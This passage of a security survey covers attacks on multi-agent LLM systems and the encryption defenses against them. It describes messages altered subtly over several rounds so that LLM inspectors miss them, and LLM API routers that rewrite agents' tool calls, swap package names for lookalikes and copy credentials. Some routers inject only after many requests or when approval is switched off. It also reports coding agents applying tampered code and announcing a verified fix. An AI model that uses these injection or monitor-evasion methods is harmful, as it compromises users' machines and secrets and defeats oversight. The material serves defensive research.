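The exam results differ far more. The next table compares results on the biology questions from the original experiment with results on the science and mathematics questions from the new one. One table in the original paper reverses the CAMEL figures that another gives for the tree and the complete network, so both cells show both figures.

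| Structure | AutoGen, He and colleagues | AutoGen, Lun and colleagues | CAMEL, He and colleagues | CAMEL, Lun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 20.1% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 57.9% | 48.7% or 68.2% | 1.4% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 83.7% | 48.7% or 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Random | 51.5% | 78.2% | 52.4% | 3.1% |

He et al. concluded that the chain is the most vulnerable structure, but it was the least vulnerable in the new AutoGen runs. The two experiments used different models, questions and attacker wording, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Lun et al. treat the absolute rates as only indicative. Neither set of figures is a sound basis for choosing a structure.

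An and colleagues found more directly that structure is a poor guide to how vulnerable a system is. When they kept the connections fixed and changed only the agents' roles, an attack that nearly always worked with one set of roles became largely ineffective with another. They also noticed that attacks can fail because the agents are bad at carrying out instructions in general. CAMEL resisted attacks best in their tests, but it solved only 14.4% of the programming tasks even without an attack. This might also explain some of CAMEL's low figures in the table, although those tests used a different model.

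### Small changes over several rounds

In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker that controls some of the links between agents and watches the conversation over many rounds. Their attack, called MAST, uses a small model that they trained to choose a goal suited to the team's task and to work towards it through a series of slight alterations rather than forceful instructions, which are easy to notice. It may also change nothing in a given round.

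The agents ran on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They were arranged in three structures and given six kinds of task covering programming, research and exam questions. MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of tasks. A separate LLM inspected the messages for tampering, and MAST scored between 67.5% and 82.6% for escaping this inspection. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the targeted agent-in-the-middle attack, which succeeded in 47.6% to 81.8% of tasks and scored 29.6% to 48.5% for escaping inspection.

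The comparison of success rates somewhat favors MAST, because it could choose a goal that fitted the task, while the older attack had a fixed one. The difference in detection is more informative, because it shows that how well an inspector catches clumsy alterations is a poor guide to how well it catches careful ones.

In one example, MAST altered some quantities in the agents' reasoning about a physics question during the first two rounds of discussion. It changed nothing in the third round, but the agents still agreed on a wrong answer. By then they were repeating the errors in their own reasoning, so someone who investigated only the last round would have found only genuine messages.

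With GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents' model, MAST succeeded in 63.1% to 86.3% of tasks. Yan and colleagues call the decline marginal, but on exam questions in one structure the rate fell from 78.7% to 63.6%. A study by He and colleagues also found that using a stronger model in the team lowered the attack's success rate, while giving the attacker a stronger model raised it. It is hard to predict from these results how teams built on late-2026 models would fare, since attackers can use those models too.

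### Changing the model's response

Newer models offer less protection when the attacker does not need to persuade them. Luo and colleagues placed their attacker in an LLM API router. The router lets the model answer, then rewrites one execution-bearing field, a part of the response, such as a file edit, that the agent's software applies whatever it contains. They ran their own copy of new-api, a widely used open-source router, so the attack took the same path as real requests. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

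The main experiment used bugs in the web framework Django, taken from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Public tests check whether a repair works. The researchers added a hidden security check, and the router tried to insert a security weakness into the repair without breaking it. This was feasible for 12 of the 18 bugs they considered, giving 60 runs across the five models.

The repair failed the hidden security check in 69.0% of those runs, compared with 10.5% without the attack. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of them, compared with roughly 60% without the attack. These are separate rates over the same runs, so the repair both failed the security check and passed the public tests in between 20.7% and 51.7% of them. The paper's introduction combines the figures as if the public tests had passed in all of the 69.0%. If the six unsuitable bugs counted as failed attacks, the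 69.0% would drop to 46%.

In a larger experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems, 62.4% of solutions passed the public tests under attack, compared with 65.4% without the attack. Of the solutions that passed under attack, 99.7% contained the weakness. Luo and colleagues call this outcome false-green verification, because the developer sees a green check mark on compromised code.

In another test, Claude Code was used for a Django repair. The router changed one line so that the website no longer neutralized text from untrusted users, which would let an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers. Claude Code applied the line as its own work, all the unit tests passed, and it reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models.

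The method also works outside programming. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests agents in ten professional roles, the router misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that the model reads, succeeded in 42.6% of tasks when the instructions were in the user's request and in 28.1% when they were in data the agent retrieved. Luo and colleagues warn that this comparison is "not like-for-like". Prompt injection has to get past a model trained to resist it, but the router acts after the model has finished, so that training does not protect the response on its way back.

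On AgentDojo, another set of agent tests, the router's attacks succeeded in 72.5% of cases, while the agent still completed 50.3% of its users' tasks. A user who gets the expected result has little reason to check what else the agent did.

An orchestrator is in the same position as this router whenever it relays a patch, a command or a payment order that the receiving agent executes directly. The persuasion experiments are a better guide when the receiving agent reads the message and decides what to do.

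### Why inspecting content does not establish its origin

A filter that reads messages works best when the alteration is out of place. He, Dai and colleagues (*To trust or not to trust*, 2025) ran the refusal version of the agent-in-the-middle attack on CAMEL teams with a small Llama model, where it succeeded in 73.5% to 94.6% of tasks. (Pengfei He also led the original study, so this is not an independent replication.) They then added a filter that examines how a model distributes its attention over a message and scores the message for six faults, including falsehood, irrelevance and poor writing. The filter flagged 79.5% to 87.1% of the altered messages, along with 6.7% to 9.6% of messages in runs without an attack. The attack's success rate fell to between 14.1% and 24.8%.

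The weakened programs from the router experiments looked like normal code, unlike an order to refuse an ordinary exam question, which is easy to recognize as suspicious. Luo and colleagues tested the programs with several detectors set to allow 5% false alarms. A filter for statistically unlikely text caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django repairs. A classifier for prompt injection caught 2% of the APPS solutions and 9% of the Django repairs, and a set of policy rules caught none of either.

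Better detectors would raise these figures, but a filter that judges only the words of a message cannot tell a forgery from a genuine message with the same wording. Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes has good reason to write "pay invoice 17, 4,000 euros". If the orchestrator forges exactly that order, the filter must accept both messages or reject both. None of the six faults in the attention-based filter concerns who wrote the message.

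A filter can do better if it compares the message with other evidence, such as the invoice itself. Li and colleagues tested a detector that checks each message against what the receiver has learned from other sources. It prevented 32.2% of attacks when applied to the 20% of channels they ranked most critical, and the system's accuracy without an attack was 93.3%. But in a hub, all the other sources arrive through the same intermediary. An orchestrator that delivers both the order and the invoice can change the amount in both. The comparison protects the payment agent only if the agent gets the invoice some other way.

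Filtering can also lead a team to remove the wrong agent. He, Dai and colleagues tested a rule that removes an agent if the filter flags more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries. The rule cut the success of the agent-in-the-middle attack to 2.5% or less, and they report that it identified 100% of malicious agents. But no agent in those runs was malicious, and the rule removed an intact agent that had been acting on altered messages. This stopped an attacker who controlled only that agent's inbox, but a hostile hub could alter the next agent's messages instead, and the team would lose its honest members one after another while the hub stayed in place.

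A receiver needs to check both where a message came from and whether its content is true, since the purchasing agent may still have copied the wrong amount from the invoice. The receiver can check content using only the message's words, but establishing origin requires the sender to attach something the intermediary cannot produce, such as the provider's signature that Luo and colleagues propose for model responses.

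## Routers and gateways in use: evidence from measurement and incidents

Luo and colleagues showed that a router can rewrite a model's response without the agent noticing, but they ran the router themselves. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that already do this to their customers. They bought access to 28 LLM API routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into the tool calls they relayed.

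### Testing 428 routers

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the tests. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a programming agent running in an isolated sandbox. The agent worked on tasks that called for shell commands, package installations and file changes, and it ran every tool call it received. The sandbox checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice.

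The researchers also sent secrets through the routers. Some were canary credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use reveals a leak. Another was the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding a little cryptocurrency.

A router counted as injecting code only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled. It counted as touching an AWS credential only if somebody later used that credential, so a router that only stored it would not be counted.

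| Behavior | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Injected it only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.25%) |
| Took cryptocurrency with the planted key | 0 | 1 (0.25%) |

Across both groups, 2.1% of routers injected code. The theft of cryptocurrency came to less than $50.

The injection rate looks higher for paid routers than for free ones, but only one paid router injected anything. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1% to 18% for paid routers and 0.9% to 3.9% for free ones. The absence of AWS credential leaks among paid routers is also weak evidence, because a sample of 28 would contain no case about 30% of the time even if paid routers leaked credentials at the free routers' rate. Liu and colleagues conclude only that paying for access does not prove that tool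 calls arrive intact.

Those intervals assume a random sample, but most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Two open-source templates account for most of the free routers, and several routers may resell the same upstream service, so the 400 routers provide fewer than 400 independent observations. The rate could also be too low even for this sample, because some routers may have had triggers that the tests did not activate. The share of routers may differ from the share of traffic, since one large service may have more users than a hundred small ones.

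### A later sample without injections

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. They sampled a different part of the market, choosing services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They also sent standalone requests without planted secrets and never ran the returned commands, so they could have missed a router that injects code only in autonomous sessions. The sample is also small. If 2.1% of all routers injected code, a sample of 20 would include none about two times in three. The two results are compatible, and Wu and colleagues warn against pooling them.

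They did find other irregularities. Four routers returned tool calls although the request had explicitly disabled tools. One router produced 24 of the 30 such calls, and none occurred in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than the official service did for identical requests. The account balance at one of the five confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

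Wu and colleagues do not accuse any operator of malice, and it is hard to tell from outside whether any of this was deliberate. A router may report extra tokens because it adds its own hidden instructions to each request or because it inflates its token counts. A forbidden tool call may be an alteration by the router or a mistake by the model.

### Four kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues distinguish four attacks. In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call after the model produces it, for example by replacing an installer's address with the attacker's. The tool's name and the format stay the same, so the call looks valid to the agent's software.

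Dependency-targeted injection changes only the name of a package in an install command. In the researchers' example, the attacker changes "requests", a common Python package, to "reqeusts", which they have already registered. The command still downloads from the usual registry, so a filter that checks only web domains will let it through. The malicious package also stays on the machine for later sessions.

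With conditional delivery, the router behaves normally until a trigger occurs. One of the free routers began injecting code only after 50 requests, so a customer who tried it with ten would have found nothing wrong. No test of fixed length can rule out a longer delay. Another router injected code only when the agent was running in "YOLO mode", in which tool calls need no human approval, and the project used Rust or Go.

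In secret exfiltration, the router searches messages for credentials and keeps copies of what it finds, which may include keys in files the agent has read. It leaves the messages unchanged, so the customer still sees correct answers.

To test whether agents would notice altered calls, the researchers built a hostile router and sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None of the agents checked that a response matched what the model had produced. The altered calls arrived in a valid format 100% of the time for payload injection and 99.6% for changed package names. A permission prompt could still have stopped them at the next step, so these are not rates of successful attack. Xie and colleagues later designed a router that runs in protected hardware to block all four attacks.

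### How honest routers become part of the problem

Routers often buy their access from other routers. In an example from the paper, a developer pays a reseller on Taobao. The reseller uses keys from an aggregator, which reaches the company that runs the model through OpenRouter, a large routing service. Each intermediary reads the plaintext, but the developer has chosen only the first. The count of 17 routers does not necessarily mean 17 dishonest operators, because a credential may have leaked further up the chain.

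Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how traffic reaches people it was not meant for. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens through it, including more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone else had picked up the key, but they could read the sessions of people who had never heard of them.

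In the second study, the researchers set up weakly secured relays on 20 web domains and 20 IP addresses. The relays drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 IP addresses, and other services then began routing real customers through them. About 2 billion tokens passed through the relays, exposing 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran tool calls without approval, so a simple payload injection would have been enough to execute a command on the user's machine.

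The operators who used these relays may have wanted only cheap capacity, but by using them they gave an unknown party control over their customers' agents.

### What the client can do alone

The researchers tested three defenses that need no help from the model provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log records every request and response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, so the user can later work out what a bad router saw or changed.

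| Defense | Payload injection | Changed package name | Conditional delivery | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Record only | Record only | Record only | None |

The test cases were synthetic, and the gate's perfect score applies only to attackers who do not know about it. The gate missed every case in which the attacker hosted the malicious file on a permitted domain, or first placed a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run later. With false alarms limited to 1%, anomaly screening caught 43.5% of payload injections but almost no changed package names. None of the three defenses prevents a router from copying secrets.

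### Whether agents carry out altered calls

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues followed altered tool calls through to execution in tests of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real software bugs. They wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and adding compromised packages. In each run, their router replayed a recorded session and altered one response. They tried each call on each bug, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

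The router replaced the whole response with the malicious call, added the call to the genuine response, rewrote the accompanying explanation to match the call, or had a model regenerate the whole response so that the tampering was not visible. Without extra defenses, the agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

Stricter settings did not help. Claude Code's plan mode uses instructions to limit the model to reading and planning, but the router adds its call after the model has answered. Automatic review failed because the review requests went through the same router. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the result does not apply to a developer who reads every command.

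The attacks were also hard to notice from task completion rates. Across four models, the share of tasks Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

An allowlist similar to Liu and colleagues' policy gate blocked 30.8% to 44.1% of the malicious calls. The gap is probably because Liu and colleagues tested their gate on calls it was built to catch. Of Fu and colleagues' 400 calls, 123 create or edit a file, which can do damage without naming any domain or package. Separate LLM reviewers, which the researchers contacted directly at the providers' official addresses, blocked 39.1% to 64.4%. Between 9% and 53% of what they blocked was harmless, depending on the reviewer and the type of alteration.

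Three bugs and one run per combination are too few to expect the exact percentages to hold in other projects. The failure of automatic review is more general, because the router can tamper in the same way with any check that passes through it.

### LiteLLM: an attack on a trusted gateway

A company can avoid unknown resellers by running its own router. LiteLLM is the best-known open-source router, with more than 240 million downloads from the software library Docker Hub by mid-2026. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages.

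According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used when building releases. Crosley adds that the attackers stole a token for publishing on PyPI. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, describes a file in version 1.82.8 that ran a credential-stealing script every time Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that many companies use to run their services.

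Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives a period of about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* dates the quarantine to 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. A company checking whether it installed a bad version should use the longer period. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it uses fixed versions of its components.

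Liu and colleagues cite the incident as large-scale payload injection, because anyone who controls a gateway's code can rewrite every tool call. But Coopersmith, FutureSearch and NHS Digital describe the theft of secrets. The incident is therefore good evidence that attackers can take over an honest operator's gateway, but much weaker evidence that they use it to alter messages. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks a system into installing an outside package instead of its own. This conflicts with LiteLLM's account, in which the official package itself was malicious.

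LiteLLM has also had ordinary programming flaws. On October 1, 2026, the Python advisory database added eleven entries about it, most of which had been public since June. The most serious for a gateway, CVE-2026-84377, let any authenticated user name a destination in a request and have the gateway send its own provider credentials there. LiteLLM checked requests for forbidden fields, but its list was incomplete and the check did not look inside nested fields. A single user could therefore steal the keys that everyone else depended on. Fixed releases appeared in August, and no version from 1.97.0 onward is listed as affected by any of the eleven flaws.

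### Attackers who look for gateways

Attackers have also broken into gateways that companies left reachable from the internet. In August, Microsoft (2026) described one such case, in which the intruders probably exploited known flaws in LiteLLM. They collected secrets from the running program, copied data from its database and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Brandefense (2026), a security vendor, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed active attacks on LiteLLM in June.

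The security company Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports sustained attacks on LiteLLM and on servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Some attackers tried to extract credentials, and others sent prompt injections without knowing what would read them. The decoys show that attackers search for such systems, but we can't tell from them what share of real gateways attackers get into.

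In June 2026, the security company Darktrace found a cloud server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency. The server appeared to have access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, according to KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a gateway like this handles identity, access to models, prompts, logs and policy. A different attacker might target these instead of mining cryptocurrency.

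### Moltbook: an open database between agents

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, vote and send each other private messages. Its founder said AI had written all the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers gained full access to the network's database within minutes at the end of January 2026.

Moltbook's public code contained a key to its database. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, as long as the operator also sets rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone could use the key to read or change everything in the database. Fortune (2026) reported the findings on February 2.

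The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, all unencrypted. Some agents had sent each other OpenAI keys in these conversations, so the mistake also endangered OpenAI accounts. An outsider could have used the tokens to post and send messages as any of these agents, and the recipients would have had no way to tell.

Outsiders could edit Moltbook's data as well as read it. Wiz could still edit an existing post after Moltbook had closed read access to the sensitive tables, so an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would later read. Moltbook fixed the last problem a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

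This was a misconfiguration, and exploiting it required neither a malicious operator nor a break-in. Wiz proved that the access existed but did not show that anyone had abused it. Moltbook could not easily rule out earlier tampering, because the posts had no signatures to check them against.

### From routers to brokers

Of these cases, only Moltbook involved an intermediary that carried messages between agents. The others concern the path from an agent to a model, and their evidence applies to messaging between agents to varying degrees.

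A broker that holds plaintext is in the same technical position as a router. Delegation chains between agents also resemble chains of routers, because the purchasing agent chooses its orchestrator but may not know which agents the orchestrator passes the task to.

Brokers can also be compromised or misconfigured, since a poisoned package or an unprotected database is dangerous whatever the service does. But an attacker would gain different secrets. A gateway stores a whole company's provider keys, while a broker may store only its clients' login details and whatever secrets the agents put in their messages, both of which Moltbook exposed.

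The 2.1% share of malicious operators in Liu and colleagues' sample does not apply to brokers between agents, because much of the sample came from a market in which strangers resell cheap access to models. A company that runs its own broker does not rely on such a reseller, so the attacks on LiteLLM are a better guide to its risks. If agents from different companies start to meet through cheap third-party hubs, researchers will need to measure the share of malicious operators among those hubs separately.

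Fu and colleagues' finding, like Luo and colleagues', carries over only where a broker or orchestrator relays commands for direct execution.

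## Encryption from agent to agent, and the case for inspection

Wiz could read 4,060 private conversations on Moltbook because the agents had sent them to the platform in plaintext. If each agent had encrypted its messages so that only the recipient could read them, the same open database would have exposed only ciphertext, the names of the correspondents and the times of their messages. A broker can still deliver such messages if the sender encrypts only the body and leaves the routing metadata readable.

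### One sealed message

JSON Web Encryption (JWE), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardized in 2015, is a common format for a single encrypted message. To send "pay invoice 17, 400 euros" in JWE, the purchasing agent takes these steps.

1. It obtains the payment agent's public key.
2. It generates a random key for this message alone and encrypts the order with it, using authenticated encryption.
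3. It encrypts the random key with the payment agent's public key.
4. It joins five parts into one text: a header that names the algorithms, the encrypted key, a starting value for the cipher, the ciphertext, and a tag that authenticates both the ciphertext and the header.

The purchasing agent then publishes the text under the payment agent's topic. The broker can read the topic and the header, but if it changes a character of the header or the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the payment agent rejects the message.

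JWE leaves several problems to the developer. Anyone with the payment agent's public key, including the broker, can produce a valid message, so the purchasing agent also has to sign its order. The broker can deliver the same message twice. If the payment agent keeps one private key for a long time, anyone who steals it can decrypt every old message the broker has stored.

Group messages are another difficulty because a JWE addressed to several recipients needs a separate encrypted copy of the message key for each one. In a team of 1,024 agents, a message to everyone else would contain 1,023 encrypted copies of the key.

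### Groups that share a changing secret

Messaging Layer Security (MLS) gives a group one shared secret and replaces it whenever the membership changes. Its designers mainly had chat applications in mind, but any program that holds keys can be a member. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, the IETF standard by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues from July 2023, assumes two supporting services. A delivery service stores public keys and carries messages, as a broker would. An authentication service confirms that a key belongs to a name. The design relies on an honest authentication service, but it should keep content secret and intact even if an attacker controls the delivery service.

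Before an agent joins any group, it uploads key packages to the broker. Each one contains a public key for encrypting an invitation to the agent, another for the agent's place in the group, the key that verifies its signatures, and a credential with its name. The agent signs the whole package. Others can then add the agent to a group while it is offline. Each key package should be used only once, to limit what a stolen private key exposes.

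The purchasing agent starts a group with itself as the only member. For each newcomer, it downloads a key package and checks the credential. It then sends a commit, which tells the existing members how the group is changing, and a welcome, which only the newcomer can decrypt and which contains the secrets it needs. The newcomer cannot use these secrets to decrypt anything the group sent earlier.

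Every commit begins a new epoch, a period in which a fixed set of members shares one secret. The members use that secret to derive a separate chain of keys for each sender, who uses each key for only one message. Every member can compute all of these keys, so senders also sign their messages to keep other members from impersonating them.

The members also need an efficient way to agree on a new secret while leaving somebody out. MLS places them at the leaves of a binary tree. Each leaf and each non-blank junction above it has a key pair. All members know all the public keys, but a member knows a junction's private key only if its leaf is below that junction. Encrypting a secret once to a junction's public key can therefore reach a whole subgroup.

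### Removing one agent from a group of four

Suppose the purchasing agent has created a group with a payment agent, a bookkeeping agent and a stock agent. The purchasing and payment agents share a junction. The junction above the bookkeeping and stock agents is still blank, and all four agents know the private key at the root. The company then discovers that someone has broken into the stock agent, and the purchasing agent removes it from the group.

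1. The purchasing agent blanks the stock agent's leaf and discards the old root key, which the stock agent knows.
2. It generates a new key pair for its own leaf and a random secret for the junction it shares with the payment agent. A one-way function turns this secret into another one for the root, and turns that one into a "commit secret".
3. It encrypts the junction's secret with the payment agent's public key and the root's secret with the bookkeeping agent's public key. It encrypts nothing for the stock agent.
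4. It broadcasts a commit that contains the new public keys and the two ciphertexts.
5. The payment agent decrypts the junction's secret and computes the other two from it. The bookkeeping agent decrypts the root's secret and computes only the commit secret.
6. The three remaining agents combine the commit secret with a secret left over from the old epoch. The result is the secret of the new epoch.

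The broker may deliver this commit to the stock agent too. The stock agent can remove the outer layer of encryption, which uses the old epoch's keys, and it knows the leftover secret from step 6. But it never had the private keys needed to decrypt the two ciphertexts inside, so it cannot obtain the commit secret. Without the commit secret it cannot compute the new epoch's secret, so it cannot read what the others write from then on.

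Once a member has seen a proposal to remove somebody, Barnes and colleagues forbid it to send ordinary messages until a commit has put the proposal into effect. They do not restrict who may propose or carry out a removal, so MLS would have allowed the stock agent to remove the payment agent. The company's own software has to set and enforce rules about who may remove whom.

### What a removal costs in a large group

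In the group of four, the purchasing agent made two encryptions for the two remaining agents, the same number it would have made without a tree. The tree reduces the number in larger groups, as shown by the figures below, which follow from the standard's rules for one agent removing another from a group of 1,024.

| Method | Encryptions needed |
|---|---|
| A separate copy for each remaining agent | 1,022 |
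| MLS, if the remover has just created the group and nobody else has committed | 1,022 |
| MLS with no blank junctions before the removal | 9 to 18 |

The lowest figure applies if the removed agent is the remover's neighbor in the tree, and the highest if it is in the other half. Removing an agent blanks every junction above it, so the remover has to encrypt separately to nodes below the blanked junctions.

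A new group gains no efficiency at first because most of its junctions are blank. Each commit fills in the junctions between the committing agent and the root, so commits take less work as more agents make them. The Stack's *RFC 9420 aka Messaging Layer Security (MLS)*, an overview by a team that helped design the protocol, calls this a "short warm-up period". A team of agents that exists for ten minutes may spend most of that time warming up.

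A common alternative gives each member its own sending key, which it shares with the others over private channels. This works well until the group has to recover from a break-in. Each of the 1,024 agents would then have to send a new key to the 1,023 others, which takes more than a million messages.

Commits are also harder to manage when membership changes often. All members must apply them in the same order, and if two agents commit at the same time, only one can succeed. This matters little for groups of people, because their membership changes slowly. An orchestrator that starts and stops subagents every few seconds might do better to keep them out of the main group and give each one a small group of its own.

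### Old messages, later messages and the model call

Forward secrecy means that an attacker who breaks into an agent today cannot decrypt last week's messages. MLS members achieve this by deleting each key right after using it. Post-compromise security lets an agent whose secrets were copied recover by committing new keys. The copied keys stop working once the other members have processed the commit. Barnes and colleagues suggest renewing keys every few hours or days. If the attacker also copied the agent's signing key, the agent needs a new credential as well. An attacker who is still inside the agent can take part in the renewal, and then the only remedy is to remove the agent from the group.

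Forward secrecy is weaker in practice if plaintext survives elsewhere. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, the April 2025 companion document by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, points out that applications often keep decrypted messages, which an attacker who finds them can read without breaking any encryption. LLM agents are especially exposed because an agent keeps recent messages in its context to work with them, and its software often logs the messages too.

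The agent also has to send the message to its model. If it does so through an LLM API router, the router receives in plaintext what the broker could not read. End-to-end encryption between agents protects messages only between one agent's software and the other's, so if a company encrypts this path but buys model access from an unknown reseller, the reseller can read the messages instead of the broker.

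### SLIM and its settings

MLS encrypts messages but does not deliver them. The open-source project AGNTCY combines MLS with message delivery in Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM), which can carry A2A traffic. According to AGNTCY's February 2026 announcement of version 1.0, routing nodes forward messages by names such as "agntcy/production/search-agent/a3f9k2", while a session layer inside each agent handles encryption, group membership and retries. The routing node software does not include the session layer, so a node never needs the keys.

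This is a sound design for a broker, but it hides content only if the developer turns MLS on. In AGNTCY's code examples, the developer does this for each session by setting the "enable_mls" parameter. In the November 2 Internet-Draft *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026) call MLS optional and write that SLIM's security depends on how each deployment configures it.

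| Setting | When it is on | When it is off |
|---|---|---|
| TLS on a connection | Outsiders on the network cannot read the traffic | Outsiders can read the headers, and the content too if MLS is off |
| MLS in a session | Routing nodes hold ciphertext and routing metadata | Routing nodes hold the content in plaintext |
| Identity binding | An agent checks that a peer's name matches its verified identity | The name is only an address for delivery |
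| Replay protection | Agents reject repeated session control messages | The draft does not require them to |

Earlier descriptions were less careful. The abstract of the February draft by Muscariello and colleagues mentioned end-to-end encryption through MLS without calling it optional. In a companion draft from July, Muscariello and colleagues (2026) wrote that SLIM's use of MLS ensures secure communication "even through untrusted intermediaries". That is true when a session has MLS on, so a buyer who sees "SLIM" on a product sheet still has to ask whether MLS is enabled.

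The draft also has no official standing. Four Cisco engineers submitted it as individuals, the IETF has not adopted it, and it will expire in May 2027 unless they renew it. The MLS standard it builds on has been through the full IETF process, and several academic groups have analyzed its security.

Connecting SLIM to other systems can shorten the path over which its messages stay encrypted. SemStreams' *SLIM Bridge Input Component* (2026), for example, translates between SLIM's encrypted messages and the format used by NATS, an internal message system. The bridge almost certainly has to decrypt messages to translate them, so SLIM's encryption ends there. Agents behind the bridge depend on whatever protection NATS offers.

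### Keys from a web domain, and data that stays encrypted

In the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another open-source project, each agent has a decentralized identifier, a name that leads to a document with its public keys. In ANP's own method, did:wba, that document sits on a web server under the domain in the agent's name. Two agents get each other's public keys from these documents, agree on temporary session keys and encrypt their messages with them, and a relay between them forwards the ciphertext. The relay does not supply the keys, which is an advantage over a broker that runs its own directory, but the agents depend on the security of each other's domains and web servers.

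MLS and ANP protect a message only until the intended agent decrypts it. The agent may then repeat private data to a person or another agent who should not have it, and there is no guarantee about what an LLM will do with what it has read. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan et al., 2025) addresses this risk with four levels of protection, ranging from unrestricted exchange to computation on data that stays encrypted, for which it can use homomorphic encryption. At the highest level, a payment agent could add up a supplier's invoices without seeing any single amount.

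Homomorphic encryption is much slower than ordinary computation, and it suits fixed calculations such as a sum. An agent that has to interpret a free-form instruction still needs to read it in plaintext. AgentCrypt therefore complements an encrypted channel between agents rather than replacing it.

### What the broker can still do

Assume that MLS is on and that every agent has the right keys for the others. The broker's four powers then look like this.

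| Power | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Reading | The content is hidden, but addresses, times, sizes and the group's identifier are visible |
| Changing | Receivers reject an altered message |
| Withholding | The broker can still do it, and the agents can detect it only in part |
| Repeating | Receivers reject a second copy from the broker, but a fellow member can repeat a message |

Metadata can reveal what agents are doing. If the purchasing agent usually sends the payment agent one message every Friday but sends forty on a Tuesday, the broker's operator may guess that the company is paying its suppliers early. The operator can also see when a group's epoch changes, which often means someone has joined, left or renewed keys. SLIM's headers contain the source and destination names and a session identifier, and a name like "search-agent" describes the agent's work.

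To reduce this leakage, agents can use MLS to encrypt the messages that change the group's membership and pad the others to hide their length. Beurdouche and colleagues also suggest sending messages through relay networks such as Tor and delaying non-urgent ones by random amounts. Padding uses more bandwidth, and delays slow down agents that wait for each other's answers. Even with these measures, the operator of a broker that copies each message to every recipient still knows who the recipients are.

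Withheld messages are harder to deal with. MLS senders number their messages, so a receiver that gets the sixth after the fourth can tell that one is missing. But if the broker drops the last message, or everything from one agent, the receiver sees no gap. Beurdouche and colleagues conclude that users must treat poor delivery "as a customer service matter". The purchasing agent can at least treat invoice 17 as unpaid until it receives a confirmation signed by the payment agent.

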